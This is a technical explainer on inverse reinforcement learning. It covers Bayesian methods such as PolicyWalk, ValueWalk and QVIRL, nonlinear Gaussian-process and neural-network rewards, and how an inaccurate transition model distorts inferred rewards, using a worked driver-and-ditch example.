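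The entropy derivation assumes that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of known features. The likelihood version also works with other forms, including Gaussian-process and deep rewards. The expert does not have to be optimal, but any mistakes have to follow the softmax pattern. A driver who consistently overestimates the risk of the ditch does not fit this pattern. The model assumes that the driver plans with the learner's transition probabilities, so the extra caution appears in the inferred reward as a stronger dislike of the ditch.

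On a road map, this amounts to assuming that drivers know which roads exist and roughly how long each takes to drive, which seems reasonable for professional taxi drivers in their own city. Google's demonstrations come from people who had navigation switched on, so many had probably seen the app's travel-time estimates. Those estimates may have brought their beliefs closer to the learner's model, but the app's earlier recommendations may also have influenced the routes from which the new model learned.

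## Bayesian inference: a probability distribution over rewards

Maximum-entropy methods return a single set of reward weights, even when other weights explain the demonstrations almost as well. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed inferring a probability distribution over rewards instead. The learner starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible each reward is before any observation, and uses Bayes' theorem to update it to a posterior based on the expert's choices. If the demonstrations are compatible with many rewards, the posterior is wide, and a cautious planner can account for this uncertainty. The calculation still assumes that the transition model is known.

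### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert tries to maximise its total reward and is no longer exploring with occasional random actions. They also assume that it follows a stationary policy, meaning its probability of taking each action in a given state never changes. Each choice is then independent evidence about the reward, and the probability of the whole record is a product over its state-action pairs. The pairs need not form a continuous path. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists this as one of the method's advantages, since the learner can use partial demonstrations or scattered single choices.

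The probability of one choice, given a reward R, is

P(a|s,R) = exp(αQ\*(s,a,R)) / Σ exp(αQ\*(s,a',R))

where Q\*(s,a,R) is what an agent with reward R would earn on average by taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. As α, the learner's confidence in the expert, rises from 0, the model moves from expecting random choices towards expecting perfect ones. Multiplying by the prior gives the posterior, up to a constant:

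P(R|D) ∝ P(R) Π P(a|s,R)

where D is the set of demonstrations and the product runs over its state-action pairs.

The prior lets a researcher include knowledge about the task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform distribution between two limits when nothing is known. If most states probably have negligible rewards, a Gaussian or Laplace distribution centred on zero suits the task better. For planning problems, where a few goal states have high rewards and the rest have low ones, they propose a Beta distribution with peaks at both ends of the range. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm from 2000 finds the most probable reward under a Laplace prior if the expert is optimal and the learner knows the expert's whole policy. The algorithm's tie-break therefore amounts to a prior belief that most rewards are close to zero.

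### Ten choices at the junction

Suppose the learner in the shortcut example considers only three penalties for the ditch, 10, 20 and 40, and starts by treating them as equally likely. It knows that q = 0.1 and α = 1. It then sees the driver take the shortcut seven times and the safe road three times. The log-odds of the shortcut are 3 − 0.1d, which gives:

| Penalty d | Log-odds of the shortcut | Probability of the shortcut, p | p⁷(1 − p)³ | Posterior |
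|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 88.1% | 0.00070 | 24% |
| 20 | 1 | 73.1% | 0.00217 | 75% |
| 40 | −1 | 26.9% | 0.00004 | 1% |

Dividing each number in the fourth column by the column's total, 0.00291, gives the posterior. The true penalty of 20 is the most probable, but d = 10 still has a probability of about one in four, because a driver with that penalty could easily take the shortcut only seven times in ten.

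Ramachandran and Amir divide the likelihood of each choice by a normalising constant, but their formula for the posterior merges these constants into one, as if they did not depend on the reward. Without the denominator, the same ten choices would put 99.9 percent of the probability on d = 10. The smallest penalty would be the most probable whenever the driver took the shortcut at least once, and the three trips on the safe road would have no effect. Later papers generally write out the denominator as a sum over actions.

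More data narrow the posterior, and data from a second environment can narrow it faster. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) multiplies the likelihoods of demonstrations from several environments, each with its own known transition model. Another ten dry-weather choices with the same split would raise the probability of d = 20 from 75 to 91 percent. If the learner instead saw ten choices in the rain, when q = 0.2, and three of them were shortcuts, the probability would rise to 99.4 percent.

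### What cancels from the posterior

A full record of the demonstrations includes the state that followed each action, so its probability contains a factor P(s'|s,a) for every observed transition. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis show in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) that these factors cancel from the posterior because they are the same for every reward. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) likewise treats them as a constant.

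The learner still needs the transition model to compute Q\*. In the example, q determines every probability in the table. Only the evidence that the outcomes provide about the model cancels. Suppose three of the seven trips on the shortcut had ended in the ditch. With q = 0.1, the chance of three or more is only 2.6 percent, so a person would start to doubt the figure for q, but the posterior over d would stay at 24, 75 and 1 percent. Feature matching would respond to the extra accidents, but by changing the penalty rather than q.

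### The PolicyWalk sampler

A learner can list the posterior for three candidate rewards, but not for every combination of rewards in a hundred states. Ramachandran and Amir therefore draw samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This is a random walk through the possible rewards, designed to visit each one in proportion to its posterior probability. Their version, PolicyWalk, moves on a grid of reward functions:

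1. Pick a random reward for every state, and compute the optimal policy by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.
2. Propose a neighbouring point on the grid, where the reward of one state is slightly higher or lower.
3. Compute the Q-value of every action in every state, under the proposed reward and the current policy.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one the policy chooses, run policy iteration again, starting from the current policy.
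5. Move to the proposed reward if its posterior probability is higher than that of the current one. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
6. Return to step 2. After many rounds, the average of the visited rewards approximates the posterior mean.

Policy iteration needs the transition model, and so does the calculation of Q-values in step 3. For a fixed policy π, the values of all states are

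V = (I − γP^π)⁻¹ R

where I is the identity matrix and P^π is the matrix of transition probabilities between states under that policy. The matrix stays the same until the optimal policy changes, so PolicyWalk can reuse it for many proposals. This makes each round cheaper than solving the whole problem again. But each round still compares two posterior probabilities, and both depend on Q-values that the learner computed from P.

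Ramachandran and Amir proved that, with a uniform prior, the number of rounds the walk needs grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof requires the limit on the rewards to shrink in proportion to 1/N. They call this harmless because multiplying the inferred rewards by a constant afterwards does not change the best policy. But with such small rewards and a fixed α, the model implies that the expert acts almost at random when N is large. Increasing α to compensate would break the condition the proof relies on.

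### The 2007 experiments

Ramachandran and Amir first tested the method on randomly generated MDPs with 10 to 1,000 states, drawing the reward of each state from a Gaussian distribution. They simulated two kinds of expert. One learned its policy by Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the learning rate so that this expert came reasonably close to the optimal policy without reaching it. The other maximised its reward over the next k steps, with k slightly below the horizon of the task.

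With both experts, PolicyWalk did substantially better than Ng and Russell's algorithm. Its inferred rewards were closer to the true ones, and a policy based on them lost less of the true reward. Neither expert follows the softmax rule exactly, and the learner used a uniform prior although the true rewards were Gaussian, so the method seems to tolerate some error in these two assumptions. The learner had the correct transition model, however. Another experiment, in an MDP with 16 states, compared samples from the posterior with the rewards that had led an expert to the same trajectory, and the two sets looked very similar.

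Ramachandran and Amir also tested whether a better prior would help, using simulated adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon, collecting treasure and avoiding guards and traps. Each state records the agent's position and facts such as whether it has the key and whether a door is locked. States that differ in only one fact often have similar rewards. For example, a locked door no longer matters once the agent has the treasure. Ramachandran and Amir expressed this similarity with an Ising prior, a formula from the physics of magnets that links the values of neighbouring points. It gave significantly more accurate rewards than a uniform or Gaussian prior.

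Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later got much weaker results from PolicyWalk. In their version, the starting point mattered most, and the sampler improved only slightly on the initial reward. They call the exponential likelihood without its denominator an "ad hoc choice" and probably the weakest point of the approach. Their own model uses a normalized softmax policy with a prior over its α, so the learner infers both the expert's reward function and how reliable the expert is. In experiments on random MDPs and mazes, where the learner again knew the dynamics, policies computed from the inferred rewards outperformed the expert on the expert's own reward function, averaged over 100 runs.

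### Why the average reward gives the best policy

Ramachandran and Amir proved that a learner minimizes its expected loss over the posterior by following the optimal policy for the posterior-mean reward. A policy's loss is the difference between its value and the best achievable value.

The proof rests on the fact that, for a fixed policy, value is linear in the reward. An agent that follows π from state s visits each state a certain number of times on average, with later visits discounted. If w(s,π) is the list of these numbers, then

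V(s) = w(s,π)·R

and the average of V(s) over the posterior is w(s,π)·E[R]. The policy with the highest average value is therefore the one that is optimal for the average reward, E[R].

At the junction, the posterior-mean penalty is 17.9. Suppose light rain raises q to 0.16. The average value of the shortcut is then −0.16 × 17.9 = −2.86, slightly better than the safe road's −3. A learner that planned with the most probable penalty, 20, would value the shortcut at −3.2 and take the safe road, which is worse by 0.14 on average.

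The visit counts w(s,π) depend on the transition model, and the proof assumes that model is fixed. If the learner is unsure of q as well as d, planning with the average of each can fail. Suppose it considers q = 0.05 with d = 40 and q = 0.2 with d = 10 equally likely. Both fit the driver's 73.1 percent, and both make the shortcut worth −2. But the average q is 0.125 and the average d is 25, which would make the shortcut worth −3.125. The learner would take the safe road, although the shortcut is better under both possibilities. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis expected planning to be the main difficulty with unknown dynamics, noting that a posterior over transition models is often easy to maintain but computing the optimal policy for it is harder.

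Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), prefer the most probable reward to the posterior mean, even when the dynamics are known, because the mean also averages over rewards that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour. Their example is a chain of five states, with a reward of 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other returns to the left end. The optimal policy always takes the first action, and the learner sees the expert take it in every state. Even with a prior centred on the true rewards, the posterior mean leads to a policy that stays at the left end once it is there, while the most probable reward leads to the optimal policy.

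This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the average loss over all the rewards in the posterior, not the loss for any single one. Choi and Kim's larger tests, on gridworlds of 576 and 1,024 states, gave mixed results. When the learner had the true Gaussian prior, the most probable reward lost less value than the mean on all four problems where they report both. With a uniform prior, it lost less on three of the four, but the mean was closer to the true reward weights every time. They report no results for the sampler on the problems with the most features.

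Choi and Kim also showed that many earlier methods search for the most probable reward under some prior and likelihood. The 2008 maximum-entropy method is one of them, with a uniform prior and the path formula as its likelihood.

### Hard and soft future values

The Bayesian likelihood looks like the softmax policy from maximum causal entropy but uses different Q-values. Ramachandran and Amir set the value of a future state to the largest of its Q-values, while the causal-entropy model uses the soft Bellman equation. In Gleave and Toyer's recursion, the soft Q-value at the last decision is just the immediate reward, so the two models agree there, as they do at the junction.

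The Bayesian likelihood and the causal-entropy model disagree about earlier decisions. Suppose that, before reaching the junction, the driver can take a motorway straight home with a penalty of 2, or drive to the junction with no penalty. The best option at the junction is also worth −2, so the Bayesian likelihood predicts an even split. The soft value of the junction is log(exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = −1.69, so the causal-entropy model predicts that 57.8 percent of drivers will head for it. If the drivers actually split evenly, a learner using the Bayesian likelihood infers the correct d = 20, while one using the causal-entropy model infers d = 24.6.

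Each formula makes a slightly odd assumption about the driver. With softmax choice at the junction, the driver will average −2.27 from there, because they sometimes take the worse road. The Bayesian likelihood assumes the driver ignores these future mistakes when planning. The causal-entropy model includes them but adds a bonus of 0.58 for the entropy of the choice, as if having two roads to choose from were valuable in itself. The bonus makes sense if the apparent noise comes from reasons the observer cannot see, as in the economists' version, but less sense if it comes from error.

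### ValueWalk: sampling Q-values instead of rewards

As late as 2022, Gleave and Toyer wrote that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian methods only in relatively simple environments, such as small, discrete MDPs. The main obstacle is the repeated planning in PolicyWalk. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid it by reversing the calculation. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes a set of Q-values and works out which reward would produce them:

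R(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s')

Converting Q-values into rewards takes one pass through the states, whereas converting rewards into Q-values requires solving the MDP. The likelihood depends only on the Q-values, so the learner can compute it without transition probabilities, but it needs them to convert the Q-values into a reward and apply the prior. The inferred reward therefore depends on the transition model as much as it does in PolicyWalk.

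The reversal also makes it easy to compute the gradient of the posterior. ValueWalk uses the gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a method that proposes distant but still probable points instead of small random steps. Bajgar and colleagues compared the samplers on gridworlds with known dynamics. They measured the seconds needed per effective sample, meaning the equivalent of one independent draw from the posterior:

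| States | ValueWalk | PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | PolicyWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 36 | 0.71 | 4.18 | 9.00 |
| 144 | 0.77 | 18.44 | 246.43 |

PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced posteriors with no significant difference in the nine-state gridworld. The true reward at the goal was 10, but the posterior there included mildly negative values, because an expert may exit there only to escape something worse. These values occurred only alongside negative rewards in other states, a connection that a single best estimate would not reveal.

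ValueWalk also works in continuous environments, where it uses a neural network to represent the Q-function. On three simulated control tasks, including Lunar Lander, it reached near-expert performance with fewer demonstrations than the fastest earlier Bayesian method. Its training took between 2 and 19 hours, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for the earlier method.

For these control tasks, Bajgar and colleagues did not give the learner a transition model. The learner treated the next state in each recorded transition as the only possible outcome, which they describe as a crude approximation. At the junction, a learner with the correct Q-values would compute the reward for choosing the shortcut as −2 − 0 = −2 from a clean run and −2 + 20 = 18 from a trip into the ditch. The true reward is 0. The errors average out over many trips, but the learner applies the prior to each computed reward separately.

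An appendix to the paper extends the method to unknown transition probabilities. The simpler option is to replace each probability with its observed frequency in the demonstrations. The fully Bayesian option gives the transition probabilities their own prior, puts the factors P(s'|s,a) back into the likelihood, and samples the Q-values and transition model together. Accidents on the shortcut would then provide evidence about q, and uncertainty about q would widen the posterior over d. The main experiments use only known dynamics or recorded next states.

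The joint version still uses a single transition model for both what the expert expects and what actually happens, so it keeps the assumption of rational expectations. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead infers the reward together with the expert's internal model of the dynamics.

### Learning the likelihood from other experts

Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, remove Q\* from the likelihood altogether. They assume that the learner has demonstrations from other experts whose rewards it already knows. In medicine, for example, a clinician's notes may state the goal of a treatment. To judge how likely an expert with reward R is to take action a in state s, the learner looks at what experts with similar rewards did in similar states:

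p(s,a|R) = Σ K(distance from (s,a) to (sⱼ,aⱼ)) K'(distance from R to Rⱼ) / Σ K'(distance from R to Rⱼ)

The sums run over the training examples j, and K and K' are kernels, functions that give nearby examples more weight. With this technique, called kernel density estimation, the learner can compute the likelihood without solving an MDP.

The formula contains no transition probabilities, but the behaviour of the other experts depends on the dynamics they faced. Suppose the learner knows how often drivers with penalties of 10, 20 and 40 take the shortcut in dry weather. If a new driver takes it 73.1 percent of the time, the learner can infer that d = 20. If the training drivers had been out in the rain, with q = 0.2, those with d = 10 would have taken the shortcut 73.1 percent of the time, and the learner would infer d = 10 for the new driver. The method thus replaces a known transition model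 with the assumption that all the experts faced the same dynamics.

Mandyam and colleagues proved that, as both sets of demonstrations grow, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that predict the same behaviour as the true one, provided the training rewards cover the range of possible rewards well enough. The theorem treats rewards that lead to the same behaviour as equivalent, so it does not resolve the ambiguity between them.

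In a gridworld with four states, their posterior was more concentrated around the true reward than PolicyWalk's. When there were 25 separate rewards to infer, their method found the goal but got the rewards of some other states wrong, because kernel density estimation works poorly in many dimensions. They therefore moved to rewards with a few features. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, they compressed 46 patient measurements and the treatment into three features. They measured the expected value difference, which is the true reward lost by following the best policy for the inferred reward instead of the best policy for the true one. With fewer than 1,000 demonstrations of the new task, their method's loss was lower than or comparable to that of a faster Bayesian method, even when the faster method took its prior from the same training data.

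### Variational methods

AVRIL, from *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), is the faster method in both comparisons. It uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The learner chooses a simple family of distributions, such as Gaussians, and adjusts the parameters until the distribution is as close as possible to the posterior. AVRIL trains one neural network for the mean and variance of each reward and another for the Q-function, and penalises inconsistency between the rewards and the Q-function. In its original form, AVRIL learns from the demonstrations alone.

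Without a transition model, such a learner cannot learn from what the expert avoids. In the nine-state gridworld from the ValueWalk experiments, the expert never entered the state with a reward of −30, and AVRIL estimated its reward to be about the same as that of most other states. Bajgar and colleagues point out that ValueWalk would have the same problem without its transition model.

AVRIL also has only a single estimate of the Q-function, which makes its posterior too narrow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, August 2026) introduces QVIRL, which instead fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values, including the correlations between them. QVIRL obtains the rewards from the same equation as ValueWalk. The equation contains a maximum over actions, and the maximum of several Gaussian variables is not Gaussian, so QVIRL approximates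 it with a Gaussian of roughly the same mean and variance.

They tested it on 100 random gridworlds with 64 states, with five demonstrations of five steps each, and used ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior. If a posterior is well calibrated, its 90 percent intervals should contain the true reward about 90 percent of the time. Returns are on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the optimal one 100:

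| Method | True rewards inside the 90% interval | Return of the posterior-mean policy |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 88.8% | 75.4 |
| QVIRL | 90.1% | 70.8 |
| AVRIL | 52.1% | −22.2 |

AVRIL did worse than random behaviour here, although the team had adapted it to use the known dynamics and tuned its main parameter on separate gridworlds.

The same experiment illustrates the posterior-mean theorem. The posterior-mean policy scored an average of 112.1 over ValueWalk's posterior, compared with 64.0 for the truly optimal policy. The demonstrations covered at most 25 states, and the optimal policy passes through others that could have very bad rewards, as far as the learner knows.

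QVIRL is also the first Bayesian method shown to learn from raw pixels. With 20 demonstrations of each Atari game, it scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders. IQ-Learn, a strong imitation method that gives no distribution over rewards, scored 20.0 and 740.

Bajgar and colleagues say the learner may or may not know the transition function. The learner knew it in the gridworlds, so the 90 percent coverage shows only that the posterior is well calibrated when the transition model is correct. In continuous environments, QVIRL by default uses a single observed next state for each action, as ValueWalk does. The team notes that this is exact in deterministic environments and that, in stochastic ones, many transitions from similar states improve the approximation.

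## Nonlinear rewards: Gaussian processes and neural networks

PolicyWalk gives every state its own reward, so it can describe any preference, but the rewards it learns don't carry over to a new map. A weighted sum of features does carry over, but it can only describe preferences in which each feature contributes to the reward independently. *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011) avoids both problems by letting the reward be almost any smooth function of the features. A method using neural networks followed in 2015. Both methods keep the maximum-entropy model of the expert and need the transition model at every step of the calculation.

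### A reward that no weighted sum can describe

Levine and colleagues built a test problem called objectworld, a square grid scattered with objects that each have an inner and an outer colour. A cell has a positive reward if it lies within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2. The reward is negative if only the first condition holds, and zero otherwise. The other colours are distractors.

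Suppose the reward is +1 for cells near both colours, −1 for cells near colour 1 alone and 0 for cells near colour 2 alone, and the learner has one yes-or-no feature for being near each colour. To get the cells near only one colour right, it has to give colour 1 a weight of −1 and colour 2 a weight of 0, but the sum for a cell near both is then −1. Raising the weight of colour 2 to 2 corrects those cells but gives cells near colour 2 alone a reward of 2 instead of 0.

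An extra feature for "near both" would solve the problem, but the designer would have to know which combination matters. With two colours on a 32 × 32 grid, the discrete version of objectworld has 128 yes-or-no features, which form 8,128 pairs. FIRL, an earlier method by the same three researchers, builds combinations automatically but assumes that the expert is optimal.

### Gaussian-process inference

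A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the function's values at any set of points as jointly Gaussian, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly each pair of values is correlated. Here the function maps a state's features x to its reward, and the basic kernel is

k(x,x') = β exp(−½ Σ λₖ (xₖ − x'ₖ)²)

where the sum runs over the features. States with similar features get similar rewards. β sets the overall size of the rewards, and each λₖ sets how much feature k matters. The learner infers these numbers along with the rewards. Suppose it knows one state's reward, −1, and there is only one feature. With β = 1 and λ = 1, its estimate for a state 1 unit away is −0.61, and for a state 3 units away −0.01. With λ = 0.01, the estimates are −0.995 and −0.96, so the feature hardly affects the reward.

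In ordinary Gaussian-process regression, the learner sees noisy values of the function. In this case it sees only the expert's actions, so it has to infer the values too. To keep this manageable, Levine and colleagues chose a limited set of inducing points, which are feature values where the learner estimates the reward directly. They used the states on the demonstrated paths plus some random ones. If u is the list of rewards at these points, the rewards of all states are

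r = Kᵣᵤ Kᵤᵤ⁻¹ u

Kᵤᵤ contains the kernel values between pairs of inducing points, and Kᵣᵤ contains those between each state and each inducing point. The time needed to invert Kᵤᵤ grows with the cube of the number of inducing points, but the time for the rest of this calculation grows only in proportion to the number of states.

The learner then searches for the u, β and λ that maximise

log P(D|r) − ½ uᵀKᵤᵤ⁻¹u − ½ log |Kᵤᵤ| + log P(β,λ)

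The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood of the demonstrations, the sum of Q(s,a) − V(s) over the observed choices. The others come from the Gaussian-process prior. The second term penalises rewards that are large or that differ between similar states, and the third favours simple kernels. The third term can grow without limit, because if every λ shrinks to zero, all the inducing points become identical under the kernel and the determinant |Kᵤᵤ| goes to zero. Levine and colleagues prevented this by adding a little noise to the positions of the inducing points and choosing a prior that penalises redundant points and favours kernels in which few features matter.

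Like Choi and Kim's method, this one finds the single most probable reward rather than a full posterior. Levine and colleagues mention that the Gaussian process could show where the reward is uncertain, so that a cautious planner could avoid those states, but they leave this for later work.

The basic kernel suits smooth rewards, but objectworld's reward changes abruptly at fixed distances. For continuous features, the team therefore passed each feature through an S-shaped curve whose position and steepness the learner also infers. The search can then stop at a local optimum, so they restarted it several times from random points.

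### Expected value difference

Levine and colleagues scored each method by its expected value difference, which is how much true reward is lost by planning with the inferred reward. An inaccurate reward therefore scores zero if it still leads to the best policy. In the shortcut example, the true penalty for the ditch is 20 and the best policy takes the shortcut, for an average of −2. A learner that infers a penalty of 29 also takes the shortcut, since 0.1 × 29 is less than the safe road's penalty of 3, and scores zero. A learner that infers 31 takes the safe road and scores 1, because it averages −3 instead of −2.

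### Objectworld and the highway

In the main objectworld tests, the grid had 32 × 32 cells and the agent could step in four directions or stay put. Each action had a 30 percent chance of moving the agent in a different random direction. The demonstrations were 8-step paths drawn from the softmax policy that the learner assumed. The team repeated every test on eight random grids, and also scored each inferred reward on four new grids with the objects in different places.

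With 16 or more demonstrations, the Gaussian-process method consistently found rewards that led to policies as good as those for the true reward, even though 16 paths contain only 128 choices on a grid of 1,024 cells. The results held up on the new grids and when the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. Linear maximum entropy and FIRL improved with more data but still did worse than the Gaussian-process method. Linear maximum entropy did even worse with continuous features, because the reward is further from a weighted sum of distances.

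The second test was a simulated three-lane highway, where the agent could change lanes and drive at up to four times the speed of traffic. The task was to drive as fast as possible, but at no more than twice the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. The reward is nonlinear because whether high speed is good or bad depends on whether police are nearby. With discrete features, the Gaussian-process method did only slightly better than the others on the training highway, but much better on new ones. The other methods had found rewards that worked on the training highway but depended on the wrong features.

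People also demonstrated the police task, for which the true reward was known. The method again came closest to the intended behaviour, and did about as well as it had with simulated demonstrations. Levine and colleagues took this as a sign that the softmax rule describes human error reasonably well. That is fair for this task, but the other vehicles all moved at constant speed, so people had little reason to misjudge what would happen next.

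Levine and colleagues chose tasks that are hard for linear methods. They expected linear maximum entropy to do about as well as their own method when good features are available.

### The transition model stays fixed

The new method makes only the reward more flexible. It receives the full MDP except for the reward, including the exact probability that a move goes astray, and uses the transition model to compute Q and V every time it evaluates the likelihood. The transfer tests use new grids with different object positions but the same 30 percent movement noise. Good scores on these grids show that the method identified which colours matter, but the tests don't show whether the learned reward would still work if moves went astray more often.

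In the public code library *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Alger, 2016), the functions for linear and deep maximum-entropy inference both require the dynamics as input, in the form of a table of transition probabilities. So does the function that computes the expected value difference.

### Deep maximum-entropy inference

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. The network takes the features of a state and returns its reward. The gradient for the network's weights θ is

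∇L(θ) = Σ (μ(s) − D(s)) ∂r(s)/∂θ

where μ(s) is how often the expert visited state s, D(s) is how often the model expects visits, and the sum runs over all states. For a weighted sum of features, ∂r(s)/∂θ is just f(s), and the formula becomes the gradient from the taxi study. For a network, backpropagation supplies the derivative. Each training step works as follows:

1. The network computes the reward of every state.
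2. The backward pass turns these rewards into a policy.
3. The forward pass turns the policy into expected visits D(s).
4. The learner sends the difference between observed and expected visits back through the network and updates the weights.

Both passes take the transition model as a fixed input, as in maximum-entropy IRL with linear rewards. Wulfmeier and colleagues cite the 2008 method, but their backward pass averages next-state values before taking the exponential, as the causal-entropy correction requires.

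On objectworld, a network with two hidden layers matched the Gaussian-process method, but only with more demonstrations, and it was slightly more prone to overfitting with many distractors. To simulate an imperfect expert, the team replaced 30 percent of an optimal expert's actions with random ones. In the 2011 tests, the 30 percent noise was part of the environment. The first kind of noise concerns the expert's skill and the second concerns the transition model, but a learner that saw only the path would have difficulty telling them apart.

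The network did much better than the Gaussian-process method on a new test called Binaryworld, where every cell is red or blue. A cell's reward is positive if exactly four cells in the surrounding 3 × 3 block are blue, negative if exactly five are, and zero otherwise. A kernel that compares features one by one is badly suited to this reward, because changing one cell can turn a block with four blue cells into one with five and reverse the reward, while two blocks with four blue cells can differ in eight of their nine cells and have the same reward. The Gaussian-process method produced an overly smooth reward and was inaccurate for blocks it had never seen. The network reconstructed the reward closely from 128 demonstrations.

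Wulfmeier and colleagues also gave a deeper network the raw map instead of prepared features. It learned the spatial features itself and approached the earlier performance as the number of demonstrations grew. A trained network also takes less computation to use than a Gaussian process, because the computation needed for each reward does not grow with the number of demonstrations or inducing points.

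### How a flexible reward can absorb model error

When the transition model is wrong, a simple reward may fit the demonstrations badly, which is a sign of a problem. A more flexible reward can fit them well even with the wrong model, making the error harder to notice.

Suppose the driver in the shortcut example passes two junctions. Each offers a safe road with a penalty of 3 and a shortcut that may end in a ditch, which has a penalty of 20. The probability of ending in the ditch is 0.1 on the first shortcut and 0.2 on the second, which is gravel. The driver therefore takes the first shortcut 73.1 percent of the time and the second 26.9 percent. The learner wrongly assumes that both probabilities are 0.1.

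A learner with a single penalty for both ditches has to predict the same frequency at both junctions. With equally many trips through each, its best fit is a penalty of 30, which predicts 50 percent at both and clearly doesn't match the observed frequencies. If the reward can also depend on the surface, penalties of 20 and 40 fit both junctions perfectly, which implies that drivers mind a ditch twice as much when it is next to gravel.

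The same thing can happen in any MDP if the reward is free to take any value for each state and action. Let P be the dynamics that the expert knows and faces, and P̂ the learner's model. From the soft Bellman equation, the following reward reproduces the expert's policy exactly:

r̂(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ [P(s'|s,a) − P̂(s'|s,a)] V(s')

The added term is the residual, the part of the action's value that the learner's model gets wrong. For the gravel shortcut it is (0.2 − 0.1) × (−20) = −2. The learner's model gives a 0.1 chance of reaching that ditch, so adding 20 to the penalty there accounts for the −2. A reward that depends only on the state, as in objectworld, may not be able to account for the whole residual. The Gaussian-process prior also makes the residual harder to fit, because it favours kernels in which few features matter, but enough data can outweigh the prior.

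The distorted reward is useful as long as the true dynamics stay the same. A planner that uses the penalty of 40 and the wrong risk of 0.1 values the gravel shortcut at −4, which is correct, and takes the safe road. With the true penalty of 20 and the same wrong risk, it would value the shortcut at −2 and take it, losing 1 per trip on average. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (2018) similarly found that in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the learner observes rewards directly, even a perfect reward function could lead to catastrophic planning failures if the transition model was flawed. If somebody repairs the verge and the risk on gravel falls to 0.1, the learner's model becomes correct, but the penalty of 40 keeps the planner on the safe road, and it now loses 1 per trip on average by not taking the shortcut.

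This account of absorption is an inference from the equations. Neither Levine and colleagues nor Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a wrong transition model, and in 2016 Herman and colleagues knew of no study of how well inverse reinforcement learning copes with one. There is related evidence from the Google Maps model, where the segment rewards compensated for errors in the map, and from objectworld, where the reward absorbed an error about the expert instead of the dynamics. In objectworld, FIRL wrongly assumed that the expert was optimal and learned an overly complex reward under which the expert's mistakes would have been optimal.

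A wrong model can affect the deep method differently because its gradient compares visits to states rather than choices. If the learner assumes the original shortcut has a risk of 0.08 instead of 0.1, matching choices gives a penalty of 25, while matching visits to the ditch gives 8.

If the network can also adjust the shortcut's reward, it has to match both the 73.1 percent of trips that take the shortcut and the 7.3 percent that end in the ditch. But under the assumed risk, taking the shortcut on 73.1 percent of trips would put only 5.8 percent in the ditch, so no reward matches both rates. Training would keep raising the reward for the ditch and lowering the one for the shortcut until the penalty on large network weights stopped it. In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) derived a general condition for when a policy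 in the learner's environment can match the expert's visits.

Viano and colleagues also ran what seems to be the closest test of a flexible reward with the wrong dynamics. They used the deep method on a modified objectworld where some moves sent the agent to a random cell. The share of such moves ranged from 0 to 20 percent for the expert and from 0 to 10 percent for the learner. The further apart the two shares were, the less true reward the learner's policy earned. A more robust version, which trains the policy against an imaginary opponent who occasionally takes control and makes the worst possible move, lost less reward as the gap grew. When the two environments were similar, though, it sometimes earned slightly less than the standard version.

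In this experiment, the expert and the learner actually act in different environments, and Viano and colleagues scored each policy in the learner's environment. The mismatch still hurt performance when the reward was a neural network, but the results do not show how the same reward would perform after someone corrected the learner's model, which is when the problem in the gravel example appears.

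### What later work kept and dropped

Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, kept the Gaussian-process reward but stopped planning over the whole state space. Their method considers only how small changes in the expert's actions would affect the total reward. It favours rewards for which any small deviation from the demonstrated path sharply lowers that total. The expert's path then only has to be locally optimal, meaning that it is better than nearby paths, even if a very different path would be better still.

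The method needs the derivatives of the dynamics to work out how a small change in one action affects later states. Levine and Koltun assumed that the dynamics are known and deterministic, and left random outcomes to future work. This made much larger problems feasible. They inferred rewards for simulated robot arms with up to eight links, while maximum entropy on a discrete grid became intractable beyond two links.

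In the robot arm task, a nonlinear reward also helped when the features didn't suit the true reward. When the only features were the coordinates of the arm's tip, only the Gaussian-process version of the method succeeded. With suitable features, the linear version worked too, and in a simpler navigation task it needed fewer demonstrations than the Gaussian-process version.

They also applied the Gaussian-process version to people driving in three styles in a simulator. The true rewards for these styles were unknown, so they compared driving statistics instead of computing a reward loss. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, against 158.2 for the human. The learned tailgater matched the human less closely, averaging 97.5 km/h against 115.3.

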